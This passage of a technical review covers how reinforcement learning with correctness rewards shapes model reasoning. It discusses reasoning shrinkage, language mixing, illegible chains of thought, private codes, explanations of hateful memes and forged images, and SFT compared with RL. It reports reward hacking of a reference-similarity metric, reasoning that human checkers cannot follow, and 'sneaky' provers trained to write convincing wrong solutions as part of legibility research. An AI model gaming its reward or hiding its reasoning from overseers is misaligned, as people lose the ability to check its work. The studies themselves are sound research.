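The clearest case of shrinkage comes from the *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes an audio model from the Chinese company StepFun. The model learned to reason from written examples before reinforcement learning on audio questions. The reward was 0.8 for a right answer plus 0.2 if the response contained any reasoning. StepFun also trained a version without the 0.2 for reasoning.

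Without the bonus, the reasoning shrank from about 3,000 tokens to below 1,500 by iteration 60, with the sharpest drop after iteration 30. With the bonus, it stayed between 2,300 and 2,800 tokens late in training. Both versions ended with similar rewards, around 0.75 to 0.80. On MMAU, a test of audio understanding and reasoning, the bonus raised accuracy from 76.5% to 77.7%.

StepFun describes the shrinkage as a collapse towards direct answers and argues that reinforcement learning naturally favours the strategy that uses the fewest tokens. But the stated reward does not penalise token use. A likelier reason is that short reasoning worked about as well. The same report notes that earlier audio models answered better with little or no reasoning, and if that was true here, rewarding correctness favoured shorter responses. The average of nearly 1,500 tokens is still long. Every response may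 have become shorter, or some may have skipped the reasoning entirely.

Whether the bonus pays for explanation or only for words follows from the arithmetic. Let d be the accuracy of direct answers and r the accuracy of answers after reasoning. Reasoning earns more on average whenever

0.8r + 0.2 > 0.8d, or r > d − 0.25

The reward therefore favours writing something even if doing so lowers accuracy by up to 25 points. A single vague sentence earns the same 0.2 bonus as a careful analysis, so once every response contains some reasoning, the bonus no longer distinguishes between them.

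The 1.2-point gain suggests that the longer text helped, but it is small and comes from one comparison. StepFun's previous model, Step-Audio 2, scored 78.0% on MMAU, slightly above Step-Audio-R1. The new model's big improvement was on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken logic problems, where accuracy rose from 59.1% to 98.7%. The two models differ in much more than their reasoning, but the results are consistent with written steps helping with logic and mattering little for most of MMAU.

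The bonus doesn't distinguish explanation from padding, and one printed example contains both. Asked to appreciate a pop song, Step-Audio-R1 writes in its reasoning that it is listening to the clip again, tapping its foot to estimate the tempo, and wondering whether the user is a musician. The model can't tap a foot, and the user's profession explains nothing about the song. The same passage also names a key and describes the drums, which a listener could check. The content about sound probably owes more to another stage of training than to the bonus. In that stage, StepFun repeatedly had the model write reasoning about recordings, kept responses that mentioned acoustic features, made sense and reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. The bonus can help to preserve explanations that the model has already learned to write.

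The choice of training questions also affected the length of the reasoning. When StepFun trained on questions the model had failed in all eight attempts, reasoning shrank to between 1,800 and 2,000 tokens. Some of these questions, such as naming a car's brand from the sound of its engine, were probably unanswerable. On questions the model had answered correctly three to six times out of eight, the reasoning stayed the same length. This fits the account by Wang, Gui and colleagues, because the second set produces both right and wrong responses to compare during training.

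### English, Chinese and repetition

Language mixing became well known in January 2025 through DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its base model had learned from text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese, and a right answer earned the same reward whatever languages the reasoning before it used. Training included a weak KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the team also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how far the text could drift within each 400 steps, but not over the full 10,400.

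To train DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included R1-Zero output that human annotators had filtered and corrected. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for the share of words in the target language.

Under that reward, a right answer would earn an extra 0.95 if its reasoning were 95% English and 0.60 if it were 60% English, on top of its other rewards. Reasoning consisting only of "Okay, let me see" would earn the full 1. The reward makes text readable only in the sense that it is in English, and people had to supply or correct the examples that made it pleasant to read.

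The fix was incomplete, as *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 still mixed languages. It is also unclear how far developers should try to prevent mixing. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies reinforcement learning with checkable answers as the stage that triggers mixing, and reports that forcing a model to reason in one language made it less accurate. But the first study found that restricting the reasoning to Latin or Chinese characters improved answers to questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Both results make sense if models reason best when they can use the languages they know best.

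Training can also push a model to reason in only one language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that under GRPO, reasoning reverts to the language that dominated pre-training, and performance drops severely in languages that had little training data. Someone who asked a question in one of those languages may find fluent English reasoning no more readable than a mixture of languages.

Repetition has a simpler cause. A correctness reward doesn't penalize it, and a reward for length encourages it. When the VisualThinker team rewarded its model for every token, the model kept restating where a giraffe was.

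### Right answers that people can't check

Before DeepSeek-R1, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether people could follow text shaped by a correctness reward. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), they trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only right answers. The solutions grew longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Later they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

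The researchers then gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors were reliable on solutions from the starting model, but less accurate and slower on solutions from the model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. The decline was largest on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a person most needs to check the work. Some of the decline must come from length, since 45 seconds is very little time to check a long solution. But the researchers also found the text hard to understand, and a small KL penalty hadn't prevented this.

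Their remedy trains the model alongside a much smaller one, the verifier, which reads solutions and learns to tell right ones from wrong ones. The larger model sometimes plays a "helpful" prover, rewarded for right solutions that convince the verifier, and sometimes a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that convince it. The sneaky solutions force the verifier to look for real errors. After several rounds, contractors could check the helpful solutions as well as they could check the starting model's. Accuracy also rose, but less than with the correctness reward alone, a shortfall the researchers call a *legibility tax*.

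Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose splitting the work between two models. The first is trained only for correctness, and the second, the translator, rewrites the first model's solution in a form that a weaker system can check, keeping the same answer. This is attractive for checking whether an answer is right, but anyone who wants to know how the first model reached it still needs to test whether the translation is faithful to that model's reasoning.

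### Newer evidence on drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, have since given the problem a mathematical form. They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = average over questions of KL( human language ‖ π )

where "human language" is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. They prove that a correctness reward sets no upper limit on drift, because the model can move its reasoning anywhere as long as right answers don't become less likely. Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit, since every step has to keep the model at least as close to its target texts as it was at the start. How readable those texts are still depends on who wrote them.

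A further theorem states that limiting drift also limits the reward a model can reach. Sullivan and Koller suggest that readable reasoning may therefore reduce performance in the most advanced models. The theorem doesn't show this, because their definition of drift also counts changes in the answers. For example, if people answer a question wrongly 10% of the time, and a model writes exactly the same reasoning as they do but answers wrongly only 1% of the time, whatever it wrote, its drift is 0.14. If it answers wrongly once in 10,000 attempts, the drift is 0.60, and it grows without limit as the errors vanish, even though the reasoning stays the same. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that a wrong chain of thought followed by a right answer has changed its meaning. That is fair, but it is a problem of consistency more than of readability.

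Their experiments show more about what happens in practice. They trained three small text-only models on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, with either a correctness reward or written solutions, and repeated each run five times. To measure readability, they showed other models the first part of each chain of thought, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to.

| Model | Right answers before training | After correctness reward | After SFT | Readability, correctness reward minus SFT |
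|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Before training, Qwen often gave the right answer and then lost credit by continuing with another question. Counting those answers as correct, it could already solve about 61% of the problems, so much of what it learned was to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn how to solve the problems, and their text became harder to read than text from supervised training. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of learning something new. Copies of Llama and Gemma trained with the same recipe also had more trouble reading each other's text than the supervised copies did, so each run seems to have drifted in its own direction.

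This is an early result from three models and one dataset. Llama and Gemma still got most problems wrong, and some of their text may have been hard to follow because the reasoning was confused. However, the pattern was the same when they were compared with less-trained supervised versions of similar accuracy, which makes that explanation less likely. The study didn't include multimodal models, so it doesn't show what happens when a model can rely on a picture instead of the text.

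Large models produce stranger examples. Sullivan and Koller reprint a passage of GPT-5's internal reasoning, from an evaluation by the research group METR, that includes fragments such as "Ear illusions." They also cite a 2025 study by Jose, who removed illegible passages from otherwise valid reasoning and found that performance dropped considerably, so the model was apparently using them.

A weaker model can serve as a reader too. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of thought from twelve open models and gave two small models longer and longer openings of the correct ones. A chain scored well if the small models could finish the problem from it. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the twelve, ranked eleventh on this score. Accuracy and usefulness to a weaker reader had a modest negative correlation (−0.39)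 overall, but Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy and first in usefulness, so the two can go together. The twelve models were trained very differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a correctness reward.

### Commas, first words and private codes

The idea that training on success alone can produce a private code is older than chain-of-thought training. In the method of Lei and colleagues, one network picks words from a review and another predicts the rating from them. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) points out that the two can succeed without picking meaningful words. For example, if the first network picks the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, the second can tell the rating from the position alone. The selection is short and sufficient for a perfect prediction, but it explains nothing. The first network could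 also pick a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones.

Something similar happened with a review that compared a beer to swamp water. One version of the method, which guessed the rating before choosing words, picked a full stop, "looks", "no" and "no". The remedy was a third network that tries to predict the rating from the words left over. Training penalises the selection if this network succeeds, so the informative words have to go into the rationale. With this addition, the method picked "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing" (lacing is the foam left on the glass).

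A chain of thought could carry the same kind of code. If "Looking closely" always came before A and "Examining the image" before B, removing the phrase might change the answer, so the text would pass a test of causal importance. The old remedy is hard to apply here because the whole picture is supposed to contain the answer, and a chain of thought doesn't divide the picture into chosen and leftover parts.

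Agents that learn to communicate have drifted in a similar way. As Sullivan and Koller recount, Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) found that simple agents with a shared goal invented a language-like code from abstract symbols. Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) started with language models that already knew words, had them play games in which one had to identify what the other was describing, and found that the meanings of words shifted. Two agents had to agree on a code in those experiments, but a model that reads its own reasoning doesn't need a second agent.

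### What the defences reach

Format rewards depend only on the form of the output. Wang, Gui and colleagues found runs with almost perfectly formatted output whose reasoning had little to do with the input. StepFun's bonus has the same limit. Language rewards and style checks, like those for GLM-4.5V, assess the wording and can make nonsense and repetition less common, but a fluent stock phrase in the right language still satisfies all of these rewards and checks.

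The KL penalty does somewhat more, because it keeps the text close to the starting model's way of writing. This helps prevent private codes if the penalty is strong enough and the reference model stays fixed. It does little to prevent stock phrases that the starting model already used. When Wang, Gui and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, the reasoning rarely became more dependent on the input.

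Stopping training early keeps a version of the model from before its text deteriorated, but the reward may not show when to stop. In experiments by Wang, Gui and colleagues, the text became more generic well before success rates fell. In those by Jia and colleagues, consistent accuracy peaked early, although ordinary accuracy ended higher than it began. Choosing when to stop therefore requires measuring the text during training. Stopping early may also lose some accuracy, and it can't improve reasoning that was empty from the start.

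Of these defences, only training against a verifier, as Kirchner and colleagues did, targets whether a reader can use the text to check the answer. For a multimodal model, the verifier would also need to be given the picture, or it would miss invented findings as the text-only consistency judges do.

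## Explaining yes-or-no labels: hateful memes and forged images

In content moderation and forgery detection, right-or-wrong rewards give a model very little information to learn from. The label has only two values (hateful or harmless, real or fake), so a guess is right about half the time, whatever the model wrote before it. But a moderator who has to defend removing a meme needs to know whom it attacks and how.

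### What GRPO did for memes

In October 2025, Mei and colleagues measured the effect of GRPO on such explanations, mainly with HatefulMemes, a dataset that Meta released in 2020. Some of its harmless memes are copies of hateful ones with only the picture or only the caption changed, so a model can't reliably classify them from either one alone.

They measured accuracy by macro F1, on a scale to 100, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each label and averages the two scores. GPT-4o mini rated each explanation from 0 to 10 by how well it matched the human-written reasons in HatReD. A score of 5 or 6 means the explanation captures some of the key points.

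| Training of Qwen2.5-VL | F1, 7B | Quality, 7B | F1, 3B | Quality, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on labels, answers without explaining | 75.0 | – | 71.9 | – |
| None, explains first | 65.9 | 5.0 | 52.5 | 3.3 |
| SFT on labels, explains first | 74.5 | 5.0 | 62.3 | 3.6 |
| GRPO, explains first | 74.5 | 5.2 | 63.4 | 3.8 |
| ExPO-HM, explains first | 81.1 | 6.2 | 74.7 | 5.1 |

At 7B, the GRPO model scored half a point below a model that gave no explanations, and at 3B, 8.5 points below. The quality of its explanations hardly changed. On the yes-or-no question, they averaged 28 tokens, a sentence or two.

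People also rated the 7B model's explanations and found that the verdict followed from the explanation in 96% of cases, so the growing contradiction between explanation and answer that other teams saw in visual mathematics is not the main problem here. But they rated helpfulness at only 1.6 out of 4, where 1 means too vague to support a moderation decision and 2 means usable only with major edits. In one meme, a caption about a sandwich maker that doubles as an ironing board accompanies a picture of a woman. The GRPO model explains the meme as a joke about a kitchen appliance and so calls it benign, missing the insult.

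Mei and colleagues blame the weakness of a yes-or-no reward, but their baseline also learned from finer labels, so its results don't isolate the effect of that reward. It began with supervised training on labels for the type of attack and the group under attack, and they describe its GRPO stage in their ablation study as a random mixture of fine-grained and yes-or-no questions. Even with the finer labels, it was poor at identifying the type of attack, with an F1 of 36.5 for dehumanizing memes and 18.4 for mocking ones. A model trained with GRPO on yes-or-no labels alone might have done even worse.

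### A policy manual and finer questions

Their remedy, ExPO-HM, imitates the training of human moderators, who study a rulebook and practise on specific violations before they make overall judgments. It changes the model's training in three ways.

The warm-up uses a *policy manual*, a list of short definitions that a person compiles once from the dataset's annotation guidelines. It defines seven types of attack, such as presenting a group as subhuman, and five protected characteristics, such as religion and disability. The model is given the meme and the manual and learns to output the right category, without any written explanations to learn from.

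GRPO then trains only on fine-grained questions for the first half of its steps. These require the model to explain and then name the attack or the group. A partly right list of categories gets partial credit, and naming too many lowers the score. In the second half, these questions alternate evenly with the yes-or-no question. This order nearly doubled the average length of explanations on the yes-or-no question, from 28 tokens to 52.

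The last change adds a reward for *conditional decision entropy*, which measures how unsure the model is of its verdict once it has written its explanation:

H(d | e, x) = −Σ_d π(d | e, x) · log π(d | e, x)

where x is the meme with its prompt, e the explanation and d a possible verdict. In bits, the entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it is split evenly between yes and no. The reasoning behind the measure is that a good explanation should leave the model sure and right. The bonus h earns depends on whether the verdict is right:

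| Entropy h | Bonus if right | Bonus if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.2 × (0.5 − h)/0.4 | 0.2 × (h − 0.1)/0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 0.2 |

A model that is 99% sure has an entropy of 0.08, so it gains 0.2 if it is right and loses 0.05 if it is wrong. At 95%, the entropy is 0.29, and the bonus is about 0.11 if right and 0.09 if wrong. At 80%, the entropy is 0.72, and the bonus is 0 if right and 0.2 if wrong. These amounts are added to the usual rewards of 1 for a right answer and 1 for the format.

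Adding the changes one at a time to the 7B model gave these results:

| Training | F1, hateful or benign | F1, type of attack | F1, target group | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO baseline | 74.5 | 61.2 | 64.5 | 5.2 |
| With the policy manual | 75.8 | 70.8 | 70.2 | 5.6 |
| With finer questions first | 78.4 | 74.3 | 76.1 | 5.8 |
| With the entropy reward | 81.1 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 6.2 |

The full method beat GRPO by about 5.5 points on both MAMI, a set of misogynous memes, and PrideMM, a set about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement. On HatefulMemes, its explanations also scored higher with four other judge models and on a measure of text similarity. People's ratings of their helpfulness rose from 1.6 to 2.2, which is still close to "usable only with major edits". They found every verdict consistent with its explanation.

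### Which warm-up mattered

A second comparison keeps the finer questions and the entropy reward and changes only the supervised warm-up.

| Warm-up | F1, hateful or benign | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 5.2 |
| Yes-or-no labels | 73.5 | 5.1 |
| Human-written explanations | 79.2 | 5.7 |
| Fine-grained labels | 78.9 | 5.6 |
| Fine-grained labels with the policy manual | 81.1 | 6.2 |

Without a warm-up, combining finer questions with the entropy reward produced explanations of the same quality as ordinary GRPO. The first premise seems to have failed here. If the model rarely names the right kind of attack, GRPO has little to reinforce, however detailed the question. Fine-grained labels solved this almost as well as human-written explanations did, even though assigning a category takes far less work than writing an explanation.

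The method therefore needs no written explanations, but it still depends on human labour. HatefulMemes has 8,500 training memes, and people had labelled the hateful ones with the types of attack and the groups targeted. Labels such as "dehumanizing" and "religion" already give a moderator much of the explanation they need, so the model only has to connect them to the picture and the caption. A platform with detailed rules may already have such labels from its own moderators, but not if it recorded only which posts it removed.

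### Sure, but for what reason

The entropy reward is easy to compute because it needs no judge or reference explanation, but it rewards confidence even when that confidence doesn't come from the explanation. A model that can tell the answer from the picture alone can write a stock phrase, answer with near certainty and receive the full bonus.

The bonus doesn't reliably reward justified uncertainty either. Suppose that after some explanation, "hateful" is the right verdict 60% of the time. A model that matches those odds by picking "hateful" 60% of the time is right in 52% of cases and averages 0.62 points from the correctness reward and the bonus combined. A model that always picks "hateful" with complete certainty averages 0.70. Mei and colleagues point out that in their experiments, ExPO-HM's confidence matched its accuracy better overall than the baseline's did, and that its mean entropy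 was lower for right verdicts (0.019) than for wrong ones (0.048). But even 0.048 corresponds to more than 99% confidence, so a moderator would see almost no sign of uncertainty when the model was wrong.

They also report a strong correlation (−0.78) between entropy and judged quality, but the 60 data points are training runs, not individual explanations. Better-trained models have lower entropy and higher judged quality, which doesn't show that a given model's more confident explanations are better than its less confident ones.

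Some of the gain in judged quality may come from better detection. HatReD has reasons only for hateful memes, and the judge sees the model's verdict. If the judge gives 7 to explanations of memes the model flags and 2 to those of memes it misses, a model that flags 80% instead of 70% raises its average from 5.5 to 6.0 without explaining any flagged meme better. When Mei and colleagues reworded the judge's prompt to cap the score at 2 for missed memes, the averages barely changed, so the judge had probably been giving those low scores already.

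The printed examples show both the progress and the reasons for doubt. For the ironing-board meme, ExPO-HM generates the correct explanation, that the joke dehumanizes women by using a woman's body as a household object. For a picture of dogs captioned "a group of men", it also gives the right label, hateful, but part of the reason it gives is that the meme shows prejudice against animals.

### Teaching the background separately

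ExPO-HM still fails on memes that depend on outside knowledge, such as one that uses the September 11 attacks to make a point about immigration. Xu, Wang and colleagues address this problem in *Learn Before You Judge* (September 2026). They also doubt that a model should learn to explain and to judge in the same training task. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write an explanation and then a label, it reached an F1 of 70.9 on HatefulMemes, compared with 75.2 for a copy trained only on labels.

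Their method, ProKDA, trains the model in stages:

1. GPT-4o receives each training meme with its label and target group, searches Wikipedia, and writes what the caption conveys, what the picture conveys and how they work together. The model learns to reproduce this background.
2. The model learns to answer yes or no, with no explanation.
3. On memes where it remains unsure, it trains by direct preference optimization, which makes the right label more likely relative to the wrong one.

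The 7B model reached 83.4, about two points above the published figure for ExPO-HM. Omitting the background stage lowered its score to 80.3, so training on plain yes-or-no labels, with extra training on the uncertain cases, comes close to ExPO-HM's accuracy without any explanations. There is little reason to train a model to explain its verdicts if only the verdicts are needed.

The background stage mattered much more for the explanations. Three graduate students rated them from 1 to 5 against the human-written reasons. The average soundness score was 2.14 for the untrained model, 3.51 after the background stage and 3.67 after the full training. The small further gain came from two stages of training on labels alone, although nothing in those stages rewarded explaining. Xu and colleagues think that learning to detect hate focused the explanations on hateful intent. Readability rose only from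 4.47 to 4.79, because the untrained model already wrote fluently. The students didn't rate ExPO-HM's explanations, so the study doesn't establish which method explains better.

ProKDA also differs in using separate prompts for its verdict and its explanation, so the verdict can't depend on the explanation. A moderator can use the explanation to understand the meme, but not as a record of why the system flagged it.

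### Forged images: the supervision behind two detectors

Detecting AI-generated pictures poses the same problem, with real or fake as the labels. In *RAIDX*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO, using only the two standard rewards, for the right label and the required format. The method needs no written explanations or outlines of forged regions. They describe it as needing no supervision, but the correctness reward depends on a real-or-fake label for every training image.

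The prompt also uses the training labels. For each picture, a search finds the most similar training images, and the prompt states how many are real and how many are fake. If nine out of ten are fake, the model can answer "fake" and probably be right without examining the picture. Ye and colleagues found in their plot experiments that a model can learn much less about looking at images when it has an easier way to get the answer. The counts could do the same here, although they don't seem to be the main source of accuracy. In one ablation, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 87.5% with GRPO alone and to 93.1% with the search added.

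Ten experts scored explanations for 100 images without knowing which model had written them. RAIDX averaged 82.5, against 22.5 for a supervised version of the same base model and 67.2 for SIDA-13B, an earlier detector that also explains its verdicts. This is the most favourable result for explanations learned from two-valued labels, but the test has two weaknesses. Li and colleagues don't specify what the supervised version was trained to write, and if its targets were bare labels, we would expect its explanations to be poor. All 100 images were also synthetic, so a model that found flaws in every image would have scored well. Real photographs were needed to test whether the model invents flaws.

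In *MIRAGE*, Xia, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave their model, MIRAGE-R1, far more help. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it for 4,000 steps on explanations by QvQ-Max, a larger model that was given the right label for each image. They then trained it with GRPO for only 50 steps. The model gives a first impression, its reasons, a reflection on those reasons and a final answer. In 70% of the training examples, they made the first impression wrong to teach the model to correct itself.

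MIRAGE-R1 is rewarded for more than correctness. A right final answer earns 1 point, and a right answer with a 512-token response earns another full point for length. The model also earns rewards for format and for confidence in the right label at the first impression, and is penalized for repetition. Its explanations therefore can't be attributed to real-or-fake labels alone.

The most informative part of the study compares the accuracy of different response formats, both on images from the same sources as the training data and on images from a new source.

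| Response | Familiar sources | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 96.67% | 69.07% |
| Label, then reasons | 96.12% | 72.36% |
| Reasons, then label | 93.90% | 73.13% |
| MIRAGE-R1, first impression | 97.26% | 76.63% |
| MIRAGE-R1, final answer | 97.14% | 78.13% |

On the new source, writing reasons after the label helped nearly as much as writing them before it. Text after a label can't influence it, so that gain must come from what the model learned in training. Similarly, MIRAGE-R1's first impression accounts for 7.6 of its 9.1 points of improvement over the label-only model, and the reasons and reflection add the other 1.5.

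In use, MIRAGE-R1 normally stops at the first impression. Xia and colleagues set the threshold so that about one in ten images in their development set went on to the full reasoning. For the rest, any explanation a user asks for comes after the verdict.

### Rewarding resemblance to a reference

The 2026 Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge provided written explanations, which RAIDX did without. Its dataset has 760,000 real and manipulated images. Each training image has a detailed reference explanation, and each manipulated image has a simpler one. The organisers scored both the verdict and the explanation.

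Dragar, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Aligned Group Relative Policy Optimization for Explainable Deepfake Detection*, first trained one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, both to decide whether an image was real or fake and to explain its decision. The model was heavily biased toward answering "real". It missed 44.8% of the fakes, and about 65% of its explanations opened with a generic description of an authentic picture. The researchers therefore used a separate group of image classifiers to make the decision and the language model only to explain it. On a small held-out set, the classifiers reached an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.77 for the joint model.

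After supervised training on the reference explanations, they applied GRPO with a reward for BERTScore. This metric uses a language model's word vectors to measure how similar two texts are. The average BERTScore over 10,000 test images rose from 0.686 to 0.712, the best result in the competition. But the organisers' baseline already scored 0.665, so the metric separates good and bad explanations poorly.

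In a stricter check, a judge model lists the objects and pieces of evidence in each explanation and looks for them in the reference. The combined score rose from 0.310 to 0.341, even though the reward didn't include it. The challenge calls this score "grounding", but the judge compares two texts and doesn't check either against the image, so a true observation that the reference omits counts as an error.

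A model can also hack a reward for resembling reference summaries. The reference summaries for non-experts often compare fakes to stickers or dolls, and training with GRPO made the model overuse these comparisons in ever shorter summaries, which raised the official score. Dragar and colleagues acknowledge that when the classifiers are wrong, the language model writes evidence for the wrong verdict.

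Filippov, Gushchin and colleagues (2026), in *MSU Team at the Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026*, also separated the two jobs. They trained one explainer for real images and another for fakes, partly to stop the model from inventing flaws in real images, and used GRPO only for the model that simplifies the text. Their overall explanation score was 0.557, compared with 0.495 for Dragar and colleagues, so a good result evidently didn't require GRPO on the detailed explanations.

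They also used the reference explanations to train the detector. A language model picked out the flaws that each explanation mentioned, and another model located them in the image. The detector then learned to mark these regions as well as give a verdict. Learning where the flaws were raised its score from 0.898 to 0.914 on a standard measure of how well it separates fake and real images.

### When yes or no is enough

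A correctness reward can favour one explanation over another only if they lead to different answers. Suppose the model can read the ironing-board meme as an insult to women or as an insult to a religion, and says "hateful" 90% of the time after either reading. With a yes-or-no label, GRPO reinforces both readings equally on average. If the model must instead name the group the meme attacks, it will usually be right after the first reading and wrong after the second, so the reward can favour the first.

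Whether two labels are enough therefore depends on how many reasons lead to the same verdict and whether the user cares which one is right. For a wholly synthetic picture, any real flaw justifies the verdict, such as a misplaced shadow or mismatched eyes, and the starting model can often describe such flaws already. This may be why RAIDX did so well with experts. A hateful meme usually has one correct reading, but a model can also arrive at the correct label, "hateful", through many wrong readings. Partly edited photographs pose a similar problem because the user needs to know which part is false. RAIDX's accuracy was 92% on one set of photographs with repainted regions and 66% on another, and the experts did not rate any of its explanations for such images. Li and colleagues list tampered images as a limitation.

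The GRPO baseline explained its answers badly on HatefulMemes, even though the dataset's near-identical memes should help in the same way as the paired plots that Ye and colleagues drew. The pairs can't help a model that doesn't recognise the insult, and even a model that does may answer correctly without stating it.

When the specific reason matters, the easiest remedy in these studies is to label it, using the targeted group and type of attack for a meme or the altered region for a photograph. These labels don't cover the details of the explanation, so a model that correctly marks the dog meme as dehumanizing can still write that the dogs are its victims.

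## Comparison with supervised training on written rationales

The main alternative to a correctness reward is to train the model to reproduce written explanations. Many researchers report that reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but they use "SFT" for three different kinds of training, one of which involves no explanations.

### Three baselines with one name

The kinds differ in the text that the model learns to reproduce. For the shoulder scan whose right answer is B, the targets might look like this:

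| Training | Target text | Author of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | "B" | Nobody, since the label is enough |
| Own filtered rationales | The model's own description of the joint, kept because it ended in B | The model itself |
| Supplied rationales | An account of the torn rim of cartilage, then "B" | A person or a stronger model |

MedVLM-R1, VisualThinker-R1-Zero and Audio-R1 compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on bare answers. Their results are good reasons to prefer reinforcement learning to training on labels, but they don't measure the value of explanations as training data. A fair test against written explanations needs a baseline trained on supplied rationales. It also helps to include a baseline trained on the model's own filtered rationales, because reinforcement learning uses the same kind of text, so any remaining difference must come from the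 training method.

### What each loss rewards

For an input x, training on a supplied text y* and training with a correctness reward change the parameters in these directions:

supervised training: ∇log π(y* | x)
correctness reward: E_y [ (r(y) − p) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

where y is a response that the model samples, r(y) is 1 or 0, and p is the model's average reward on the question.

Suppose that at one point in the text, only one token leads to the right answer, and the model picks it with probability q. The model gives every token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Supervised training on that token raises its score by 1 − q. The correctness reward raises it by q(1 − q) on average, because the model is rewarded only when it writes that token.

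| Chance that the model writes the token | Supervised push | Average push from the correctness reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

When the model takes a step only 1% of the time, the supervised gradient toward that step is a hundred times stronger than the gradient from rewards. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces the factor to about ten. So a supplied rationale can quickly teach the model a step it almost never takes, while under GRPO the model learns it slowly or not at all.

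A drawback is that supervised updates are largest on the words to which the model assigned the lowest probability, whether those words give the diagnosis or only reflect the author's phrasing. If a radiologist writes "unremarkable" where the model would have written "normal", the loss penalises that difference in the same way as a difference about the fracture. A correctness reward favours neither word if both lead to equally accurate answers.

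A second mismatch is that supervised training teaches the model to answer after a finished rationale written by someone else, but in use the model has to answer after its own text, which may have gone wrong partway through. Reinforcement learning and training on the model's own rationales both teach it to answer after text it wrote itself.

Supervised training also limits the model to roughly its teacher's accuracy, a limit that a correctness reward does not impose. The supervised loss is lowest when the model reproduces the teacher's way of responding, and a perfect copy of a teacher that is right 80% of the time is also right 80% of the time. Discarding the teacher's wrong answers can raise the copy's accuracy somewhat above that, but the rationales still contain only the teacher's methods.

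A model trained on written rationales also learns their errors. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) simulated problems that each require a short series of choices. Hard problems contain four choices on which the starting model has no preference, and the reference solutions are systematically wrong about three of the eight kinds of hard choice. GRPO solved 99.1% of new easy problems and none of the hard ones. Training directly on the references levelled off at 12.8% of the hard ones. If the four choices are independent, the references are error-free on (5/8)⁴ of the hard problems, or about 15%, so the model had learned nearly everything it could from the references, including their mistakes.

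Training with a correctness reward needs one label per question, while supervised training needs a written rationale for every example. The reward method takes much more computation, though, because the model has to write several responses to each question throughout training.

### Playing cards and street corners

The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), whose title became a slogan in the field. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then tested it under changed conditions. In a card game, the model sees four cards and must combine their values into an equation that equals 24. In a navigation task, it follows directions through photographs of real streets. Supervised training and reinforcement learning started from the same version of the model and used the same amount of computing.

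| What changed after training (image versions) | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, queen and king count as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10 | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Moves are "left" and "right" instead of compass directions (accuracy per move) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards are red instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Streets are in other cities instead of New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

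Reinforcement learning improved the model under every change, while supervised training made it worse. Reinforcement learning also made the model better at reading the cards, and more supervised training made it worse at this. The supervised model's 2.5% accuracy on "left" and "right" suggests that it mostly kept to the compass directions it had learned.

However, the experiment doesn't fully support the slogan. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the supervised targets contained no long chains of thought. The supervised training was therefore closer to training on answers than on full explanations. The reinforcement learning also used more than a single right-or-wrong reward. After each attempt, the model received feedback from a checking program on what was wrong, then tried again. On the text version of the card game, the gain under the changed rule was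 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking and only 0.48 points with one. Reinforcement learning also needed supervised training first. Without it, every run on the text card game failed because the starting model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer. Starting from a model with too much supervised training failed as well, because reinforcement learning couldn't undo the model's reliance on the old rule.

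### Answers, rationales and rewards on the same tasks

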